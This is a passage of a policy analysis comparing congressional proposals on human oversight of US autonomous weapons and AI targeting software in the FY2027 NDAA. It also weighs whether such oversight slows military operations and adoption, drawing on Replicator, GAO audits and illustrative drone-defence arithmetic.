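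Congress and the Pentagon were by then on poor terms after a year of public disagreements and frustration (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Two sections of the committee's draft limit travel money for Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The section headings do not connect these limits to his dispute with Anthropic, but the limits show that the committee was willing to use money to get an official's attention.

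### The House version

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its own autonomy policy and would extend that policy to mission planning. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, by the committee's Democrats, praised the bill for helping the services field new capabilities faster while Congress keeps its oversight of the Pentagon.

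The House's approach would, for the first time, extend the Pentagon's policy to software that recommends an attack or materially influences one, which the Directive mostly does not cover. This might prevent more mistaken strikes than a stricter rule for drones, since American forces used Maven against thousands of targets in Iran.

But extending a policy to a program helps only if the policy's rules are good. President Trump had already ordered an update of the Directive, with a shorter deadline and annual reviews. If Hegseth removed the senior reviews and applied what remained to Maven, he could tell Congress that he had updated the policy and covered mission planning. The Senate committee's approach carries the opposite risk, that Congress will write details into law and get some of them wrong, as the drafting problems in Schiff's bill suggest.

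The two approaches would work well together. Congress could set a few duties by statute, such as keeping records and having a means of termination, and require the Pentagon to apply them to targeting software in whatever way suits each program.

### One drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator watching live video picks out an enemy radar and sends a drone to attack it. Her commander has limited the drone to 30 minutes and an area of ten kilometres by ten. When the drone is halfway to the radar, jamming cuts its link to the operator.

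| What the drone finds | 2023 Directive | HALO Act | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar that the operator chose | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| Another radar of the same model, within the area | May attack only if approved as an autonomous weapon | May not attack | May attack if the chief tester has certified the drone |
| No radar before the time runs out | Must stop | Must stop until people have evaluated the situation | No time limit in the bill |

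The rules differ most when the chosen radar has driven away and the drone finds another one. Under the 2023 Directive, whether the drone may attack that second radar depends on whether the Pentagon approved the drone as an autonomous weapon.

Schiff would bring back the 2012 Directive's rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. The HALO Act applies the rule to autonomous weapons too, so the drone could not switch radars even with senior officials' approval. Military planners would dislike this because they most want autonomy when communications are jammed. An enemy could jam the area, move the radar a few hundred metres and perhaps avoid the strike.

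The rule might be easier to avoid than it looks. It bars attacks on targets, groups, and "general classes or specific types" of targets that an operator has not previously selected. An engineer could argue that the operator selected a type before launch, namely all radars of that model. The better reading is that the second radar is an individual target that nobody selected, but on that reading the mention of types adds little. The rule also applies only when communications are "degraded or lost", so it might not cover a munition built without a radio, though the munition would still need to stay within its limits on time, area and targets.

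Kelly's bill addresses jamming with "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". This works for a gun on a crewed ship, where a sailor can walk over and take charge, but nobody can take manual control of a drone that no signal reaches. The designers could add a second link through a satellite or have the drone circle until contact returned. Kelly's bill would also let them decide that neither was appropriate for a cheap munition. The Directive would still apply, so the bill would not allow a semi-autonomous drone to choose a new radar.

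The Senate committee's framework also includes the idea of fail-safe manual control. It might stop the drone from attacking the second radar, depending on the exact duty that Congress enacts and on what designers may treat as an exception. Beyer's bill has no rule on lost links, but for five years its verification clause would clearly bar the attack, because nobody has verified the second radar.

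### Does "ultimate human responsibility" add a duty?

The phrase sounds stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment". In Kelly's bill, it means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency" in understanding the context in which the weapon operates, supervising or stopping its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law.

The 2023 Directive already covers most of Kelly's definition. It requires training so that operators understand a weapon's limits, and it requires commanders to follow the law of war. The Directive requires the ability to supervise, intervene or terminate only for operator-supervised weapons. Kelly's definition would extend that requirement to every autonomous weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design".

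That qualifier greatly weakens the definition. Engineers who build a munition with no data link can say that an override is not appropriate to its design, even though they chose that design. In effect, the duty would apply only to weapons whose makers had already decided to include an override. The design rules repeat the qualifier, and they also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Kelly had reason to include some flexibility, because without it his bill would require the Pentagon to certify that people can stop weapons built to work without supervision, and few of those weapons could pass. But he could have written a narrower exception. For example, the law could require an override unless the chief tester agreed in writing that the mission made one impossible, in which case tighter limits on time and area would apply.

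The word "responsibility" in the title of Kelly's bill may also mislead readers into expecting a rule about blame. Schiff's and Beyer's bills require the Pentagon to name someone who answers for an attack, but Kelly's does not. His definition is about what people are able to do with a weapon, which is closer to control, so his rule concerns the weapon's design.

So the phrase by itself adds little to the Directive, but the duties attached to it add more, especially certification by an independent tester, records of each attack and a count of near misses. If Congress enacted the phrase without those duties, the Pentagon could probably comply by changing a few words in the Directive.

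### Would waivers survive?

The Deputy Secretary's power to waive senior review comes from the Directive, so it cannot override a statute unless Congress allows it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has the same limit.

Beyer's bill leaves the Directive in place and adds to it. The Deputy Secretary could still waive a drone's senior review, but the drone's users would have to verify its targets. Kelly's bill has no waiver for certification. The Pentagon might not need a waiver from the design rules, since it could argue that a feature was impracticable or inappropriate.

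Schiff's bill also has no waiver for senior review, and it has the strictest consequence for weapons that don't comply. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary would have another 180 days to review every covered weapon in use. If he could not confirm that a weapon complied with the rules on design, testing and prohibited uses, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it.

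The next lines weaken this requirement. The Secretary must send Congress a plan to fix the weapon, including any justification "for continued use of the system pending remediation". This makes little sense when the law has just ordered him to stop using it. A secretary at war would probably treat the phrase about continued use as permission to keep using the weapon.

An explicit waiver would be safer than this contradiction. Urgent needs arise, and a secretary who felt forced to break an absolute rule would weaken respect for the other rules. Congress could let the Deputy Secretary waive a review for 90 days, require notice before the weapon's first use where possible, and make renewal depend on test results. It could also prohibit waivers of legal review and basic safety tests, settling a question the 2023 Directive left unclear.

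### An expiry date

Both bills contain sunset clauses, which end a requirement on a set date unless Congress renews it. In Beyer's bill, the strictest duty, a second source for each target, would expire five years after enactment, but the duty to identify who is responsible would continue. Kelly's bill would end its reports to Congress after six years and keep its design and certification rules.

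An expiry date makes sense for a rule that depends on the state of the technology. In five years, forces may have evidence that a second source catches many errors, or that it mostly repeats the first. Beyer would ask the Pentagon to report within a year on how far his rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, so Congress would learn about their drawbacks. But the Pentagon would not have to report how many mistakes the checks caught, so members deciding whether to renew the rule would have no figures on its benefits.

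An expiry date also gives the Pentagon a reason to wait. If Beyer's bill became law at the end of 2026, its verification duty would end in late 2031. Engineers who began developing a munition in 2028 and expected to field it in 2032 could ignore the duty from the start.

Renewal is easier in defence than in most fields because Congress passes an NDAA every year. The Senate draft has more than thirty sections whose headings begin with "Extension". Four renew limits on spending related to Guantánamo Bay, including a ban on releasing or transferring detainees that Congress has renewed this way for over a decade. A temporary rule can therefore last a long time if enough members care about it, but its renewal can also fail if negotiators trade it for something else.

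It would make sense for particular methods, such as the second source, to expire and for the basic duties to be permanent. The reasons for recording who approved an attack, for example, will be much the same in 2031.

### The negotiated text of December 2026

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee released the text negotiated with the House. Negotiators had worked from the bill the House passed on 22 July and the committee's own draft. The oversight framework therefore reached the negotiations without a full Senate vote, which might have shown how much support it had outside the committee.

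The result is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), named after the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. It has nine divisions, some of which cover subjects far from weapons, such as forests and water projects. Few members will vote for or against a bill this large because of one clause on AI.

The text includes some sections on autonomy and testing. One covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, and another covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. A third covers deputy directors for Operational Test and Evaluation, the office Kelly wanted to put in charge of certification. The negotiators also kept a section on an alternative route for testing defence programmes, under the same heading as in the Senate draft.

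Whether the human-oversight rules survived is unconfirmed. The committee's announcement does not summarise the bill, and the sections on drones, vessels and testing do not show what happened to section 1653 or to the House's instruction on mission planning. Reed wrote much of the language behind the Senate framework and released the final text jointly with the chairman, Roger Wicker, but it may not include his language. Negotiators can remove whole subjects at this stage. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported on 9 December that they had taken out provisions to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely.

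Neither chamber had voted on the text when the committee released it. If the oversight rules are missing, the negotiators may still mention them in the joint explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. Negotiators often use such statements to request Pentagon briefings on subjects that Congress has decided not to legislate on. The statements do not have the force of law, but the Pentagon usually complies with these requests.

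The separate bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Kelly, Schiff, Beyer and the others would then have to reintroduce theirs, and could correct the drafting when they do.

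## Whether human oversight slows military operations and adoption

Opponents of stricter rules on military AI often argue that human oversight slows armed forces down. They may mean that waiting for a person to approve a shot takes seconds that a crew under attack does not have, or that reviews and tests add months before a weapon enters service. A rule can cause one delay without the other. For example, an automatic gun may fire instantly after years of trials, while a drone bought last week may need a pilot's decision for every attack.

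### Fifty drones in two minutes

Suppose that fifty attack drones fly towards a base at 150 km/h, and that radar detects them 5 km away. They cover about 42 metres a second, so they arrive in two minutes:

5,000 m ÷ 41.7 m/s ≈ 120 seconds.

An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve twelve. The other 38 drones get through, however good the guns are.

The table compares this with other arrangements. All the numbers are invented, and they assume that each gun needs four seconds per drone and never misses. The totals are upper limits because the last shots might come too late.

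| Arrangement | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 12 | 38 |
| The same, with radar that sees 10 km | 24 | 26 |
| Five operators share the approvals, two guns | 50 | 0 |
| One ten-second order covers the group, one gun | 27 | 23 |
| One ten-second order covers the group, two guns | 50 | 0 |
| No human decision during the raid, one gun | 30 | 20 |

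With one gun, a defense in which an operator approves every shot stops eighteen fewer drones than a fully automated one. If the operator gives a single order for the whole group instead, it stops only three fewer. Adding a second gun helps far more than removing the operator. The delay from human oversight therefore depends mainly on how many decisions a rule requires during the attack.

American policy does not require approval of each shot, although Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite such a rule. Under the 2023 Directive, an operator could select the fifty drones as one group. A commander could also switch on a supervised automatic mode before the radar detected anything, since defence against such massed attacks is exempt from senior review. The calculation would then no longer include the ten seconds.

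Some proposals come closer to requiring approval of each shot. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote that a human operator must, at a minimum, decide to "approve and engage a target" with enough time and information for genuine judgment. If this requirement applied to every interceptor, the base would fall in the first row of the table. It probably would not cover shots at the drones, because the letter concerns lethal force and the drones have nobody on board. But the same guns might also fire at helicopters, so a statute would have to specify which targets it covered.

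### What a supervisor can do, and when the link fails

With two guns in automatic mode, the base fires at a new drone every two seconds. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the guns, they will engage about five more targets in that time. She can keep the error from continuing, but she will often be too late to prevent the first mistaken engagement.

Limits set in advance can prevent some first errors. For example, a commander might allow automatic fire until 02:10 at anything that approaches from the east below 300 metres at more than 100 km/h. An airliner at 3,000 metres would then be safe even if the computer misidentified it as a drone. A friendly drone returning from the east could still be shot down, so the commander would also have to keep her own drones out of that area until 02:10. She would lose some reconnaissance, but the limits would not slow the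 gun crew.

These limits work less well if the enemy guesses them. For example, a second group of drones might come from the west, and the operator would have to widen the order in a hurry or approve each shot.

Jamming creates a harder problem when the supervisor is somewhere else. If a networked defence stops firing when it loses contact, the enemy will jam the link before attacking, but if it keeps firing, nobody can correct it. The 2023 Directive is unclear on whether such a defence may still fire when the link fails and no supervisor is on site, though Breaking Defense reads it as allowing this.

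A time limit helps because the gun can follow it without a communications link. Firing unsupervised for ten minutes at low, fast targets from one direction is much less risky than firing until somebody reaches the gun. The base could also keep a soldier beside the gun, an older solution that is perhaps still the best where people can safely stay.

A delay of a few seconds rarely matters in an attack on a building, but it can in an attack on a moving target. If a rule requires an operator to approve the attack after launch, jamming that blocks the approval stops the attack completely.

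### No public figures on review times

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many the reviewers rejected, or how long the reviews took. The claim that senior review delays weapons is therefore untested.

The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed the review, so waiting for a decision cannot have delayed any weapon before then. Officials became less open after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that they declined to answer questions for months. One senior Pentagon expert told the publication that August, "We have started that process," but said that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon was under review, but the expert did not describe its progress.

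CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the review "incredibly rigorous". A rigorous review might take three weeks or two years, depending on how much evidence the service has prepared and how quickly three officials read it. The yearly reports to Congress should give the dates of approvals. To calculate the delay, members of Congress would also need to know when each service applied and whether its engineers stopped work while they waited.

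A review requirement can also slow adoption when people misunderstand it. A programme manager who wrongly believes that policy requires a human in the loop may never propose an autonomous weapon, or may pay for a data link that the mission does not need. Nobody has counted such cases. Explaining the rules better would help, and the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 attempted this with a flowchart and a working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the earlier text had been more ambiguous and that the new one "makes it easier". Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University pointed out that one of the new exemptions might allow a robot dog carrying supplies to have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval, as long as it did not target people.

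Even a short review could seriously burden software that changes quickly. If engineers update a drone's software every six weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, and each update needs a three-month review, they will have written two more versions by the time officials approve the first. The same three-month delay would matter little for a ship that takes ten years to build.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* partly avoids this problem, because it requires a new review of a modified weapon only if the weapon differs enough to "fall outside the scope" of the earlier approval. The three officials could therefore approve a range of updates at the start, such as new radio frequencies and better recognition of the same tanks. If they made the range very wide, however, they would be approving software that nobody had written yet.

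The Pentagon could settle much of this argument by publishing the number of reviews completed each year, the median number of days from application to decision, and the share of programmes that had to pause. These figures would not reveal secrets about particular weapons.

### Replicator and its missing thousands

The closest thing to a public test of rapid adoption is Replicator, a programme Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced on 28 August 2023. She wanted the Pentagon to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the programme's former director said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in the summer of 2025, with thousands more on contract.

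*Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter Sherman, attributes the Pentagon's slowness in adopting such systems to late budgets, sequential approvals by different offices, resistance within the services and a weak American drone industry. The 2024 defence budget arrived six months late. The next year Congress passed no regular defence budget, which left spending largely frozen at the previous year's levels.

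Approvals did cause delay, but mostly approvals other than the senior review. Before the Pentagon buys a new system, a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service normally each confirm that forces need one. The Pentagon then chooses which system to buy. These steps can take one to two years. The Replicator team did many of them at once, sometimes in a single secure telephone call, and Hicks approved the first systems in less than four months. Troops received the first deliveries in May 2024.

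The Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated Replicator, discovered that it had no authority to classify information. This caused a delay because another office had to write the guide on what companies and officials could disclose.

The main text of this history does not mention Directive 3000.09. That is some evidence that senior review was not a major cause of delay, since Hicks ran the programme and could have waived the review herself. But she also signed the 2023 Directive, so she had little reason to blame it. Many Replicator systems may also never have needed the review. Hicks said in 2023 that they were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and they included the Switchblade 600, whose operator selects the target. Replicator is therefore a poor test of whether the rules on autonomy slow adoption, though it is a good test of buying drones quickly.

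Outsiders emphasise other problems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites testimony from the analyst Bill Greenwalt that the normal buying system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances. The report treats the Directive as a requirement for Replicator and does not list it among the risks to the schedule. Companies mostly complained that they did not know which systems the Pentagon would buy or where the money would come from.

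Responsible Statecraft, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports technical glitches and trouble integrating the systems. At an exercise in California in August 2025, an uncrewed boat drifted away after its rudder failed. The software on several other boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Skipping tests would have put those boats into service sooner, but it would not have improved their ability to identify objects.

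### What auditors and officials blame

Recent reviews of several parts of the Pentagon's oversight by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggest that much of it is thin. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the independent test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. That office can hardly have delayed the others, though the services' own tests might have.

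The Pentagon office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the office, although the services also have their own staff for this work. An office this short-staffed is unlikely to stop many projects, but it could delay one because nobody has time to answer a question. Filling the other seven posts would fix that without changing any rule.

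The news report *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, on a December 2025 GAO audit, describes thirteen recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policy so that troops receive weapons faster. The auditors evidently think that old test methods cause delays, but their criticism of those methods is not an argument for fielding untested weapons. In a separate review, GAO found that several agencies, including the Pentagon, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials who blame safeguards for delays may therefore lack the records to prove it.

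Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named causes of delay in a memorandum on defences against drones, dated 28 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes slow permission to use radio frequencies, arduous safety reviews, and approvals to connect equipment to military networks. For systems that have already passed their tests, Hegseth wants network approvals to take days or weeks instead of months. The article does not list a requirement for human control among the causes. Safety reviews overlap with oversight, but they can address questions other than autonomy, such as whether a jammer will disrupt an airport's radios.

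Other sources repeatedly cite money and management as obstacles to adoption. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some lawmakers worry finished prototypes go unused because the Pentagon's technology office cannot direct spending. According to Field, members of both chambers of Congress are frustrated that the Pentagon has not used flexible buying powers it already has. If the Pentagon is not using those powers, it might not use new exemptions from review either.

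### When delay costs lives

In his September memorandum, Hegseth tells reviewers to treat any delay in requests for drone defences as an operational risk. This follows from his January strategy, which ranked the danger of moving slowly above the danger of imperfect AI. The case for this ranking is strong, because officials who approve a faulty weapon may lose their careers, whereas soldiers' deaths caused by the late arrival of a good weapon are seldom recorded against any official. Hicks and Sherman describe a system in which many offices could each stop a programme, but none could make it succeed alone.

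Their best example is the mine-resistant truck that Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties in these trucks were about 75% lower than in the older Humvees. If a force were losing twenty soldiers a month in Humvees, each month of delay in delivering the trucks would lead to about fifteen more deaths. A two-month review would then be justified only if it was expected to prevent more than about thirty deaths.

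In peacetime the same two-month delay might cause no deaths, though it could leave a force less ready for the next war. The right length of a review therefore depends on how many people are dying for lack of the weapon, how likely the weapon is to be faulty and whether the reviewers would find the fault. Gates's trucks were also an easy case. GAO concluded in 2009 that the programme had succeeded partly because it used only proven technology, which allowed the Pentagon to build, test and field the trucks at the same time. The trucks also carried no risk of selecting the wrong person to shoot, as a faulty autonomous weapon might.

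The Directive already lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review in urgent cases. Officials who want to abolish the review have to explain why the waiver is not enough. They could reasonably answer that requesting one takes time and that junior staff may be afraid to ask. It is hard to judge how serious those obstacles are without figures on how often staff request waivers and how quickly they get an answer.

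### Rules on targeting software

The House proposal to extend the Directive to software that plans attacks or recommends targets raises a separate concern, that rules written for weapons would apply to much of the software in a headquarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling the extension a "big change". The proposal covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about force, including operational planning, so a program that predicts where fuel will run short could qualify.

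If a tenth of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI fell under such a rule, and each needed two senior reviews, the three officials would have about 76 reviews to do, not counting updates. A useful tool might wait behind a trivial one. The delay could also harm civilians if, for instance, the delayed tool was better than an exhausted analyst at noticing that a target was next to a clinic.

Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, thinks that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight" but wants controls that do not constrain it unnecessarily. He worries most that the restrictions will not be loosened soon enough as the software improves. This is a good reason to tie restrictions to measured results. For example, Congress could require a second analyst to check each target until the software reaches a stated error rate in trials.

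The House text would not by itself create 76 senior reviews, because it calls for guidelines but lets the Pentagon decide their content. The Pentagon could reserve senior review for software that identifies targets and have lower officials review the rest. Leaving targeting software out altogether would be harder to defend. In ChinaTalk's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Directive, described generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

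### Whether testing speeds adoption

The Pentagon assumes in its responsible AI policy that safeguards speed adoption. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 plan for carrying out that policy was meant to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" by building trust. The division in charge had orders to speed adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while removing unnecessary rules.

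The reasoning is plausible. A commander will not use a new system if she thinks it might shoot down her own aircraft. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force stopped letting the batteries fire without its permission, which made a weapon already in service less useful. A few more weeks of training on false alarms might have prevented this restriction. The West Point cadets were also more willing to follow an AI adviser's advice when they heard that the adviser was well tested.

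But none of this measures how fast armed forces adopt weapons. The cadets were deciding whether to take advice in an experiment, and the Patriot case shows the harm a failure can cause but not that more tests would have prevented it. Faster adoption is still the Pentagon's stated aim, not a measured result. A fairer test would compare similar programs with thorough and light testing, and count how many units still used each one after a year. The responsible AI office has hardly been able to test the theory properly, because seven of its ten posts are empty.

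### Accepting slower action

Many supporters of human control would keep it even if it slowed operations. In their view, a strike is lawful only if the attackers have done what is feasible to verify the target, so a commander cannot lawfully skip that step to save time. Vice President JD Vance took a similar moral position in a speech at the Air Force Academy in May 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines".

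The law of war's "feasible" standard already makes some allowance for speed. A crew with two minutes before fifty drones arrive can verify very little, and the law does not require much more. A planner who has known about a warehouse for a week can compare several sources. A statute that required the same human procedure in both cases would slow the crew more than the law of war does, and might be too lax for the planner.

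This position is weakest when delay would kill the people the force is defending. It would be hard to justify a rule by respect for human life if it let 38 drones reach a hospital so that an operator could approve twelve shots. Most supporters do not ask for such a rule. The June letter says its safeguards are fully compatible with adopting AI and should not take away a commander's authority to fight as the mission demands. For attacks on people, however, the letter would require a human decision even if the target might escape. Its supporters would accept losing some targets, and they could argue more persuasively by saying so openly.

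### What is known about China and Russia

The argument that checks put American forces at a disadvantage against China and Russia, which do without them, is hard to assess because little is public about how long either country takes to approve an autonomous weapon, how it tests one, or what its officers must do before firing. Russia's V2U munition suggests that Russia is willing to use weapons that choose their own targets, but there is little public information about how Russia reviewed it or how often it hits the wrong target. It is also not known whether Chinese forces follow the strict standard that China has described to diplomats.

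Drone production is easier to observe. Hicks and Sherman write that Iran, Ukraine and Russia each routinely make tens of thousands of cheap drones a month, and that the Chinese company DJI had nearly monopolized the commercial market for small ones. These are serious advantages, but high output is not a sign of weak human control, because a factory can make thousands of drones that pilots fly by hand. Cutting American reviews would not supply the motors and batteries needed for such output.

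Those who prioritise speed can reply that a force must prepare for the worst even if it cannot see its rivals' rules, because a Chinese swarm that reacts in one second would defeat an American force that waits for ten. This is a good reason to practise group orders and supervised automatic defence, which the 2023 Directive already allows, but a much weaker reason to skip tests, since a drone that misidentifies boats in California will probably do no better in the Taiwan Strait.

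A Chinese official who wants fewer checks can cite Hicks's promise of thousands of drones, just as an American official can cite DJI. Within days of Replicator's launch, Chinese state television presented it as a plan against China, and Chinese commentators later called it "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". By the summer of 2025, the United States had delivered only hundreds of the promised drones.
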